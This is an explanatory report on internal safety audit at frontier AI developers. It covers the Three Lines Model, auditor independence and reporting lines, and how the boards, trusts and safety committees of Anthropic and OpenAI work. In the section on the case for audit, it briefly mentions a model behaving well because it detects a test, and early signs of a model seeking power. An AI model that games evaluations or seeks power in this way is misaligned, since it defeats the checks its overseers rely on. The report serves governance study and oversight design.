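# Internal safety audit at AI developers: how boards and resources affect its independence and findings

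## What internal safety audit is and when its findings are independent

An internal audit function is a team that evaluates its own organisation's risk management, controls and governance, and reports to the board of directors independently of management. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) trace the practice to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Internal safety audit is internal audit work on the safety and security of AI systems rather than on a company's accounts.

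The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets the profession's standards worldwide in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). Internal auditors mainly provide assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement on whether a control works, made by someone who is not responsible for that control. Suppose an engineer reports that her filter blocks nearly all requests for help with a biological weapon. Because she is reporting on her own work, the board has assurance only after someone with no stake in the filter has checked how she chose the test requests, rerun a sample and compared the result with the level the company requires.

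*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". Many AI researchers use the phrase for any audit that a company's own staff carry out, whether of a model, an application or a whole organisation. In corporate governance, it means a specific office that is independent of management, reports directly to the board, and gives the board assurance about the company's risk management. Engineers who attack their own company's chatbot to find its weaknesses are doing internal audit only in the first sense, which does not require independence from management.

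### Safety teams, model evaluators and outside auditors

A developer's safety researchers and security engineers design controls or run them, and they answer to executives. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team is a borderline case. Its job is to demonstrate how the company's alignment strategies could fail, and Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill might run similar tests. To be an audit function, the team would also need a remit covering the company's risk management as a whole and a reporting line that bypasses the executives.

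Outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, mainly examine what a model can do. Internal audit examines whether the company chose the right tests, read the results honestly and then kept to its own policy. Developers also buy security certifications, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that these or the outside evaluations cover company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Both also provide little information about risks from a model that staff are already using inside the company before release.

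Outside governance auditors could examine the same things, and they are more independent of management than any employee can be. But an internal audit team can in principle see everything, all year round, while an outside firm sees only what its contract allows. A company can also combine the two by hiring outside specialists to do part of the work under an in-house head of audit, which is called co-sourcing.

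### The Three Lines Model

Large companies spread risk work over legal, compliance, security and other departments, which repeat one another's checks or leave some risks unchecked. The usual remedy is the Three Lines Model (IIA, 2020), a revision of the older "three lines of defense". It divides risk work among the people who run operations, the people who support and challenge them, and internal audit.

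Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Its research and product teams are the first line. They own the risk, so they run the capability tests, add the safeguards and make the case that the model is ready. The second line is a risk team, which writes the testing rules, monitors whether the researchers follow them and challenges results that look too reassuring. The third line is internal audit, whose members neither ran the tests nor wrote the rules. The auditors might find that the researchers tested an earlier version of the model than the one about to be released, and that the risk team approved the release without noticing. The auditors would report this to the board.

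The lines are roles, and one department can hold two of them. This matters for AI developers, whose safety teams often look independent to outsiders. The IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. Its explainer, *The Three Lines Model*, gives the reason: people who only monitor and report are close to doing third-line work, but once they set limits or write policy, they are making management decisions. A safety team that writes capability thresholds and then judges whether a model has crossed them is therefore acting as management, however candid its members are. Likewise, if the chief audit executive (the head of internal audit) also takes charge of regulatory compliance, someone else has to audit compliance.

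Some critics complained that the old version of the scheme encouraged silos, or that it implied a sequence in which audit comes last. Schuett, who had earlier applied the scheme to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), acknowledges the criticism but keeps the scheme, partly because most listed companies already use it. Its wide use suggests that developers could adopt it, but is weaker evidence that it would work on risks as unfamiliar as theirs.

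### Why the board needs its own source of information

Non-executive directors work part-time and hold other jobs. They meet a few times a year and learn about the company mostly from the executives they oversee. Even if nobody lies, directors can be misinformed, because executives decide what goes into the board papers and may give directors what they think directors want to hear. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, because the board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives (the agents) do the work and hold the information.

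Internal audit gives the board a second source of information about risk. In Schuett's comparison, the chief risk officer, who is an executive, tells the board how high the current risk is, while the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. The audit executive might, for example, point out a flaw in the method used to estimate the risk. A board that hears only from the risk officer can't tell whether a risk reported as low is actually low or was badly measured.

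A second channel to the board helps only if someone combines its reports with the board's other information. Boards also hear from compliance staff, outside auditors and evaluators. Directors who receive many unconnected reports can tire of them and still miss a gap. Schuett describes a board that believes its safety framework is effective, unaware that the company never implemented parts of it. Several accurate reports on model tests would not correct that belief.

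### The case for internal audit at AI developers

When Schuett revised his article in 2024, he found no sign that frontier developers (those building the most capable general-purpose models) had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. He relied on public information and acknowledges that companies may have had such structures unannounced or under other names. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have since signed, requires them to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets companies decide who does this work.

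Schuett expects three benefits. The one he develops furthest is that auditors would find risk practices that don't work. Dangerous-capability tests can mislead in several ways: the company may never test for some capability, laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and the people interpreting the results may want to ship the model. A model might even behave well because it has detected the test. Auditors could question how the company picks its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and hire outside attackers to probe its security. They could also check compliance with the safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all promised in their frameworks to pause work if safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. A pause is expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. An auditor who attends the meetings and reads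 the documents has some chance of noticing if people reached that conclusion before weighing the evidence.

He also expects the board to be better informed, and cites OpenAI's directors, who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Much about the episode was not public, and Schuett doesn't claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome. But the case shows that a gap between what executives know and what directors know can have serious consequences.

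The remaining benefit is that whistleblowers would have a safe place to report concerns. An engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose boss threatens to fire her for saying so, could go to auditors who don't report to that boss. Sensitive technical details would stay inside the company. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for internal audit, so there is less professional practice to draw on than for the other two benefits.

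Against these he sets three limits:

- Audit adds friction. Researchers may find it bureaucratic, and managers who fear exposure may resist it. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He regards such a delay as good for society and possibly for the company: Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.
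- Senior managers can capture the function, meaning that they find informal ways to steer it while the formal structure stays in place. Schuett cites five studies of this struggle from other kinds of organisation, and he wants outside auditors as a complement.
- Everything depends on the people. Few candidates know both auditing and AI, so developers would have to teach auditors about AI or teach AI governance specialists to audit, and probably do some of each.

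Schuett concludes that the limits don't outweigh the benefits, but he doesn't measure either. The studies he cites found that internal audit was associated with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud, but the auditors in those companies had established methods. He says such methods did not yet exist for frontier AI. He also mentions a concern from research on external audit that appearing to be audited can matter more to an organisation's standing than the substance of the audit. Of his three limits, capture is the most relevant to this concern, because a captured audit function still produces reports that look much like independent ones from outside.

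### Independence, objectivity and the two reporting lines

Auditors distinguish independence from objectivity. An audit function is independent when it is free from conditions that let the people under audit influence its work, while objectivity is an individual auditor's unbiased state of mind. The IIA treats independence as a support for objectivity, and either can exist without the other.

An auditor who helped build the company's evaluation suite within the past year may go easy on it, even in an independent audit function, because people overlook mistakes in their own work. The IIA presumes that anyone who was responsible for an activity within the previous 12 months cannot give objective assurance about it. Conversely, a fair-minded auditor may work in a function that management controls. Even if she identifies a fault correctly, an executive may refuse her the logs, narrow the audit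 or press her to change the wording, and training her to be fair would not prevent this. Both problems could easily arise at once at an AI developer that hires auditors from its own research staff.

An internal audit function's independence depends largely on whom its head reports to. This person, the chief audit executive, normally has two reporting lines. The functional line is to whoever approves the audit charter, the plan, the budget and the choice of chief audit executive. This should be the board or one of its committees. The administrative line is to whoever handles day-to-day matters, normally an executive. The IIA recommends the chief executive for this role because auditors need enough standing to get meetings and challenge senior people.

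The administrative line threatens independence when it leads to someone whose work is being audited. The IIA gives the example of a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury, which the same officer runs. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a head of safety audit who reports to the head of research and has to audit the research division's capability tests. The Chartered IIA, the profession's British body, warns that when an audit head answers to two parties, independence can be lost while still appearing intact on paper. A rough test is who could stop an unwelcome audit. If the chief executive can halve the audit budget, or remove the chief audit executive without the board's consent, then the functional line in practice leads to the chief executive, whatever the charter provides.

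### Findings that reflect stated risk preferences

A finding is an auditor's documented conclusion that practice departs from a criterion, the standard she compares her observations against. It includes the cause, the consequence and a severity rating. For safety work, the natural source of criteria is the company's stated risk preferences, meaning the levels and kinds of risk it says it will or will not accept, as written in its safety framework or approved by its board.

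A developer might promise in its framework to run a model above a certain level of hacking ability only if someone reviews the staff access logs every week. The auditor might then find that the logs exist but nobody has read them for two months, because the reviewer changed jobs and no one took over. An insider could have misused the model without anyone noticing. The gap deserves a high rating because the company made the weekly review a condition of running the model.

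A finding reflects stated risk preferences when the auditor measures practice against the limit the company adopted, rates the gap by what that limit implies, and gets that rating to the board unchanged. A "medium" rating in the access-log case would fail this test if it were chosen because a launch is due on Thursday. So would a severe rating from an auditor who personally dislikes a risk that the board has knowingly accepted. Directors may change a limit, but they should do so openly and before the audit, rather than through the wording of a report.

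Under the IIA's rules, a chief audit executive who concludes that management has accepted more risk than the company's stated appetite allows must raise it with senior management and, if they don't resolve it, with the board. The auditors don't have to remove the risk themselves. If the framework permits something reckless, an audit that only checks compliance with the framework won't report it as a violation, but the auditor can still tell the board that the criterion is inadequate.

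### Four steps from a fault to a decision

Between a serious fault in a developer's controls and a decision by its board lie four steps. The auditors have to examine the area where the fault sits. They have to detect it. They have to report it unsoftened, with the severity that the stated risk preferences imply. Then the board has to act. The chance that a fault makes it all the way is a product:

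P(all four) = P(examined) × P(detected, if examined) × P(reported unsoftened, if detected) × P(board acts, if reported unsoftened)

Each figure after the first is conditional on the step before. The four figures used here, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, are illustrative and not estimates for any company. The 0.6 for detection means that auditors find 60% of the faults in the areas they look at, not 60% of all faults. Multiplying the four figures gives about 0.27, so the board acts on about 27% of serious faults even though each step succeeds more often than not.

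Now suppose that the company hires better engineers into the audit team and detection rises to 0.9. The product becomes about 0.40. But if unsoftened reporting falls to 0.2 at the same time, the product drops to about 0.12, less than half of where it began. Out of 100 serious faults, the count goes like this:

| Illustrative case | Examined | Detected | Reported unsoftened | Board acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
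| Starting figures | 80 | 48 | about 34 | about 27 |
| Detection raised to 0.9 | 80 | 72 | about 50 | about 40 |
| Detection at 0.9, unsoftened reporting down to 0.2 | 80 | 72 | about 14 | about 12 |

In the last row, the auditors know about 72 faults and the board acts on 12. With unsoftened reporting at 0.2, the board would act on only 20 even if the other three steps were perfect. The better engineers benefit the company only while unsoftened reporting stays above roughly 0.47, where the loss in candour cancels out the gain in detection.

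The calculation leaves out cases where a board acts on a softened report, a manager fixes a fault before any report exists, or a board acts but chooses the wrong remedy. The larger difficulty is that a change at one step may affect the others. Auditors who find more give executives more reason to pressure them, so better detection could reduce reporting. It could also increase reporting, since a finding backed by solid technical evidence is harder to dismiss. Staff may confide in auditors more when the board visibly acts on bad news, which raises detection, while auditors whose board ignores bad news learn that reporting it isn't worth the effort. So nobody can work out what a bigger audit budget is worth by raising one number and holding the other three constant.

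## Audit and safety oversight bodies at AI developers today

Since Schuett looked for audit functions and board risk committees at AI developers in 2024, the visible change has been in the last of the four steps from a fault to a decision, where the board acts. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a model's release. But these committees depend on other people to find faults, and at both companies much of that work falls to staff who answer to the executives in charge of launches.

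### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual division of power. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

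Two groups elect those directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Chris Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) reports that this majority is four of the seven seats. The seven co-founders control the other three. A company they own holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and each founder who stays on has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister, president Daniela Amodei, are both founders and directors, and she chairs the board.

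Anthropic created the trust's stock at the close of its Series C funding round and let the trust elect more directors as time passed and the company raised money, up to a majority of the board within four years. Trust-elected directors became a majority when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic lists the other directors as the two Amodeis, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell.

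This arrangement could protect an auditor. Suppose Anthropic had a chief audit executive who reported to the board, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to remove her after a damaging report. If the board decided by simple majority, the four trust-elected directors could keep her even if the other three voted against her. If one of the four joined those three, she would lose her job. She would have no such protection at a company whose founders elect every director.

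The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only replace directors, who do have that power. The founders helped to select the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

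The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more sceptical in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). On his reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, even trustees who are fully independent of the founders could struggle to judge whether a test underestimates what a model can do. Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whom KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as a global health leader.

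The founders' special vote can also lapse. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, and Anthropic redeems the special share for nothing when it ends, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The whole process takes about 18 months. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. These long terms would protect directors from angry shareholders whether they back an unpopular audit or ignore it.

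### Anthropic's board committees

Schuett's finding on board risk committees no longer holds for Anthropic. KSL reports that the company's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, and the trust appointed Narasimhan. However, two part-time directors, one of whom runs a large drug company, are in no position to rerun capability tests or read access logs. They can ask hard questions about the information they receive, but someone else has to notice what has been left out.

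Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust elects most of the board. This exempts it from some governance requirements, including having an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Nominating committees commonly propose new directors and recommend committee members. If Anthropic's does this, one of the company's most senior executives has a say in who oversees its safety work. The trust's right to elect four directors limits her influence over who joins the board, but not necessarily over which directors join the safety and risk committee. Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director, a role that boards often create as a counterweight when an executive chairs the board.

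Companies listed on a stock exchange have audit committees, but these mainly deal with accounts. A Nasdaq-listed company may not have internal auditors, because Nasdaq does not require them. For this reason, the accounting firm EY lists an internal audit function as an assumption in its sample audit committee charter, which takes account of the listing standards of both big US exchanges. Even if Anthropic has internal auditors for its accounts, their work would count as internal safety audit only if their plan also covered the company's models and safeguards.

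It is also unclear who at Anthropic could stop a launch. Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model, and Frazier said he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. In April 2026 the company amended its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to say explicitly that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. It has also warned investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to shareholders. That warning would make an expensive pause easier for directors to defend. But unless some rule sends the decision to the board, whoever runs the company day to day makes it in practice.

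Who approves launches affects what an auditor's report can achieve. Suppose an auditor discovers three days before a launch that the model's safeguards have failed a test. If the board must approve launches, she can get her finding to the directors before they vote. If the chief executive decides alone, the directors may learn of the finding only after the model is in use, and would then have to order its withdrawal. Withdrawing a model that customers have started to rely on is harder than delaying its launch.

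### Who checks safety work below Anthropic's board

Most of the people who examine safety at Anthropic belong to the teams that do the safety work. The Safeguards team tests usage policies with outside experts, and the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Science team study what models can do and how they behave. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives nine examples of how it assesses risk, including regular evaluations, threat modelling, attacks by its own staff and by outsiders, tests by government institutes, and certification against an international standard for managing AI. None of the nine is an internal audit function. One could still exist, since these are only examples, but the list was a natural place to mention it.

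The main document the board receives is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and also shares with the trust. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to explaining in these reports how its models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and its safeguards relate to one another, and whether the benefits of training or releasing the models justify the risks. Such a report could inform directors far better than unconnected test scores. But someone other than management has to check it for the board, because it is management's account of its own work.

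Outside reviewers do part of that job, and Anthropic aims to have credible, independent ones review the Risk Reports. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request such a review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Of Anthropic's published arrangements, this is the closest to a functional reporting line. The trust's approval could prevent Anthropic from picking friendly reviewers, just as a board committee's approval prevents management from picking a friendly chief audit executive.

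But a reviewer's job is narrower than an auditor's, because the reviewer starts from a report that management wrote. If a Risk Report describes a system that monitors how staff use a powerful model, the reviewer can ask whether the system, as described, would be adequate. An auditor with a year-round remit could visit the team, pull the alerts from a randomly chosen week and check whether anyone had opened them. The auditor could also examine something the report doesn't mention. Approval of the reviewers protects their independence but doesn't give them any say over what they examine.

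Anthropic's review of its own compliance in 2024 shows what self-checking can achieve and where it falls short. The company looked back over the first year of its policy and published several lapses:

- It completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. A model tested in this way can look less capable than it is.
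- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic concluded that all of these posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, explaining that rushing tests lowered their quality.

The company was candid in disclosing all this, and its judgement about risk may well have been correct. Missing a deadline by three days is trivial, and a longer interval might produce better tests. The omitted techniques are more worrying because they affect whether the results can be trusted. The problem is that the company wrote the rule, broke it, discovered the breach, rated its severity and revised the rule. A separate auditor would have rated the severity and possibly discovered the breach. If the auditor had also concluded that the risk was minimal, directors would have had a better reason to believe it.

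In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets itself public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and promises to grade its progress openly. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of these goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check whether the projects have enough staff to make progress, or whether managers acted on the report. An internal auditor could check both in a few days of interviews and document requests.

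In October 2024 Anthropic described non-binding plans for an Executive Risk Council that would oversee its security programmes and periodically review whether they met the company's obligations. Because executives would sponsor the council, it would belong to the second line.

Staff can also raise concerns through an emergency alert system, a general forum for safety suggestions and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic expanded its policy on such reports in February 2026, adding a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These channels offer some of the protection for whistleblowers that Schuett hoped an audit function would provide, but they work only when someone has noticed a problem and is willing to report it. An auditor who routinely samples access logs would notice that they were going unread, which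 staff might miss.

Anthropic once described its board, supported by the trust and outside partners, as the third line in the Three Lines Model. The board then had four members, two of them executives. The present board has a much better claim to independence, but the description is still mistaken because the third line is supposed to report to the board, and if the board fills both roles, nobody below it gathers evidence for it.

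Anthropic may be moving towards a partial remedy. According to Mowshowitz, the company intends to embed outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do the same. Evaluators who work inside the company could see much more than reviewers who receive a finished report. They would resemble the outside auditors in a co-sourced audit, but without an in-house head of audit to set the plan and report the findings to the board. Whether the evaluators could also fill that role would depend on who decides what they examine and whether they may go to the directors without asking an executive first.

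### OpenAI's power to halt a release

OpenAI has documented who can stop a release more fully than Anthropic has. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company and, under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, keeps the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

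The same memorandum covers the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can require OpenAI to change its safety procedures or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This matters because the committee can act when it thinks a threshold is too lax or doesn't believe a test result. If it could intervene only when a model exceeded a threshold, whoever wrote the thresholds or ran the tests could keep it out by making sure the model passed.

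OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group normally assesses a model's risks before release and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though the committee can intervene. The advisory group is a second-line body, since it advises the executive who wants to sell the model. The committee sits above management, as a board would. None of them is an internal audit function.

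This leaves open how the committee learns that it should intervene. Suppose testers prompt a new model carelessly, so that it scores just below a threshold. The advisory group accepts the score and recommends the standard safeguards, and Altman approves the release. The committee can halt the release, but the papers show that the model passed its test and don't mention the careless prompting. Committee members who know the subject well might ask how the testers prompted the model. If they don't ask, or if the answer comes from the people who ran the test, the committee doesn't use its power to halt the release.

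Using the illustrative starting figures for the four steps, about 34 of every 100 serious faults reach the people who can act on them. Even a committee with unlimited powers would never see the other 66. Stronger powers might help indirectly, since staff may report more candidly to people who can act on what they hear. But an audit team that found and reported more faults would help more than any further increase in the committee's authority.

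The committee's independence also depends on which other boards its members sit on. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. A director who serves on both may back a launch for its revenue, then have to ask whether the foundation should stop it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, thinks the memorandum offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out charitable grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

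OpenAI has kept some foundation directors off its commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings as a non-voting observer. This helps oversight because he can compare how executives describe a model to the commercial directors with what the foundation has been told, without sharing responsibility for the commercial decision. But he hears only what executives choose to bring to the meeting, so he can spot inconsistencies more easily than omissions.

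The OpenAI foundation's 26% stake creates a conflict that separate seats can't remove. Delaying a release could reduce the value of the foundation's main investment, and so the money it has for charitable work. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable interest. But OpenAI's overseers have more formal power. The foundation controls every seat on the commercial board, whereas Anthropic's trust controls four of seven, and OpenAI's safety committee has an explicit right to halt a release. Neither arrangement makes up for the lack of a visible team that gathers evidence for the overseers.

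Outsiders can't easily tell how well either system works. Aprill points out that companies don't have to publish much about their governance. A right to halt a release can look the same from outside whether its holders examine every launch closely or approve each one after a short briefing.

### AI divisions inside larger companies

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company with long-established financial oversight. The members of Alphabet's Audit Committee are Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. The purposes listed at the start of the committee's charter are to oversee accounting and financial reporting, including internal controls, to deal with the outside auditors, and to supervise financial matters such as tax planning, treasury policy and share buybacks.

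These purposes allow auditors to work on AI safety but don't direct them to it. In a charter about financial reporting, "internal controls" mostly means the checks that keep the accounts accurate. An auditor could do excellent work on those controls by verifying, for example, that Google had booked the revenue from a cloud contract in the right quarter, without ever reviewing a capability evaluation.

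If a company like Alphabet wanted its existing auditors to cover AI safety, they would typically already have a charter, a budget, access to senior managers and a reporting line to the board, all of which a younger company would have to create. The audit team would need to add the AI division's safety framework to its audit plan and hire people who can tell a sound capability test from a weak one. It would also need directors who could understand the results, because a committee chosen for its knowledge of accounting may find a report on model deception hard to use.

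In a large company with many businesses, auditors also have to divide their time between AI safety, tax, privacy, payments and everything else. A serious finding about one model might be one paragraph in a long quarterly report, among dozens of findings about matters the directors know better. Meta and Microsoft, which also develop AI inside much larger listed businesses, face the same choice between extending a general audit team and building a specialised one.

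### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

The table shows the roles at the two companies where the division of power is clearest. "Not listed" in the audit row means only that the accounts described there do not include an internal audit function. Either company may have one that it has not publicised.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Operating teams | Safeguards, Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science and security staff | Research and product teams under the chief executive |
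| Challenge function | Outside reviewers of Risk Reports, whom the trust approves; an executive council for security, planned in 2024 | Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards to the chief executive |
| Internal audit of safety | Not listed among the company's examples of how it assesses risk | Not listed among the bodies involved in a release decision |
| Board committee | Safety and risk committee (Narasimhan and Liddell) | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit (chair: Kolter) |
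| Who elects the directors | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' 50.1% vote decides the other three | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all directors of the commercial company |
| Power to halt a release | The company may pause at any time; the prospectus leaves the final say on releases unclear | The chief executive decides; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's thresholds |

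## The risk criteria, scope and access that auditors work with

An accounting firm audits a company's books against a standard the company didn't write, such as the international accounting rules Schuett cites. AI safety has few such outside standards, so an internal auditor would take most of her criteria from a safety framework that her employer wrote and can rewrite. Her findings depend on how precisely the company worded its promises, who can change them, which parts of the company she examines and what she may see there.

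### From a risk preference to an audit criterion

A stated risk preference often starts out general, for instance that the company will be open about dangerous models. To turn it into a criterion, the auditor has to know who must do what, by when, and what record would show that they did it. Some commitments already specify most of these details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to share every final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and to update its board each quarter on reports of possible violations. An auditor can count the recipients and look for four updates in a year's board papers.

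Other promises in the same document are much harder for the auditor to check. For example, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it. If a team spends two afternoons on the question and gives up, the auditor may think this effort insignificant and the team may disagree, and the wording doesn't settle who is right. She can describe what the team did but can't call it a breach, so the company could get a clean audit on this commitment however little it did.

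Comparisons with an earlier standard fall somewhere in between. Anthropic promises to keep its classifier guards, the filters that block dangerous exchanges with a model, at least as robust as the first version. An auditor can test this only if someone kept that version or its test results. Newer attacks may defeat filters that stopped older ones, so she would have to run the same attacks on both versions. If nobody kept a baseline, she should report that, because the company cannot know whether it is keeping its promise.

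Developers can have honest reasons for vague wording. Anthropic argues that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, and it stopped listing the controls that future models will need because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, while conceding that developers may differ widely on what makes a good one. An auditor could reduce this problem by agreeing with the board, before she starts work, on what a strong argument must include. The board might require each argument to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The auditor could then check for that statement without settling the science herself.

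### A commitment worked through

If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. The table shows how an auditor would report a breach of this rule. Everything below the criterion is invented.

| Part of the finding | Content |
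|---|---|
| Criterion | The company publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. |
| Observed condition (invented) | On 2 March, evaluators told the Responsible Scaling Officer in writing that a new internal model met this description. The company published its analysis on 21 April, 50 days later. |
| Cause | Nobody had the job of starting the 30-day count, and the staff who write the analyses heard about the model three weeks late. |
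| Consequence | For 20 days longer than the policy allows, employees and the public relied on an analysis that understated the risk from models in use. |
| Rating | High |

The rating depends on what the late analysis contained. If it concluded that the existing safeguards were adequate, "medium" might be fair, since the delay withheld information but did not change the danger. The table assumes that the analysis led managers to restrict the model, so staff used it for 20 extra days without restrictions that the company considered necessary.

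A full report also contains a recommendation, management's response, the person responsible for the fix and a due date. Gomez and colleagues include all of these in a sample finding about incident logs. In the sample, routine deletion had removed parts of conversations before investigators could study them, so the company couldn't determine why an incident had happened. They rate the finding as medium and recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days.

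Suppose that the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy, disputes the finding in the table. The officer says that weighing the evidence took three weeks and that the determination came only on 23 March. By that count, the company published on day 29 and met the deadline. The auditor can't prove otherwise, and the policy gives the same officer the job of interpreting unclear passages. She can report that the count starts whenever the person bound by the deadline reaches a determination, and she could recommend starting it from a recorded event, such as the date of the evaluators' message.

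### Who may change the criteria

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust cannot veto the changes, but it elects most of the directors who vote on them. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect.

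Between revisions, the officer has a lot of influence over what the policy means in practice. The officer interprets the policy, approves decisions to develop and deploy models, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy and receives reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Staff can instead report violations to an executive outside the officer's reporting line, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a director. But a doubtful interpretation that nobody complains about can remain in effect indefinitely. A written log of interpretations would let an auditor see whether the officer's interpretations tend to favour faster releases.

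The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Because management drafts the report, an auditor should check that nobody has disguised a marginal-risk argument to avoid the extra approval.

The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, and five of them took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An auditor has to apply the version that was in force on the day of the event. If she uses the version on the website at the time she writes her report, she may miss a breach or report one that never happened.

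### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

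The current version still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern models able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
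- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if competitors are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

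Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

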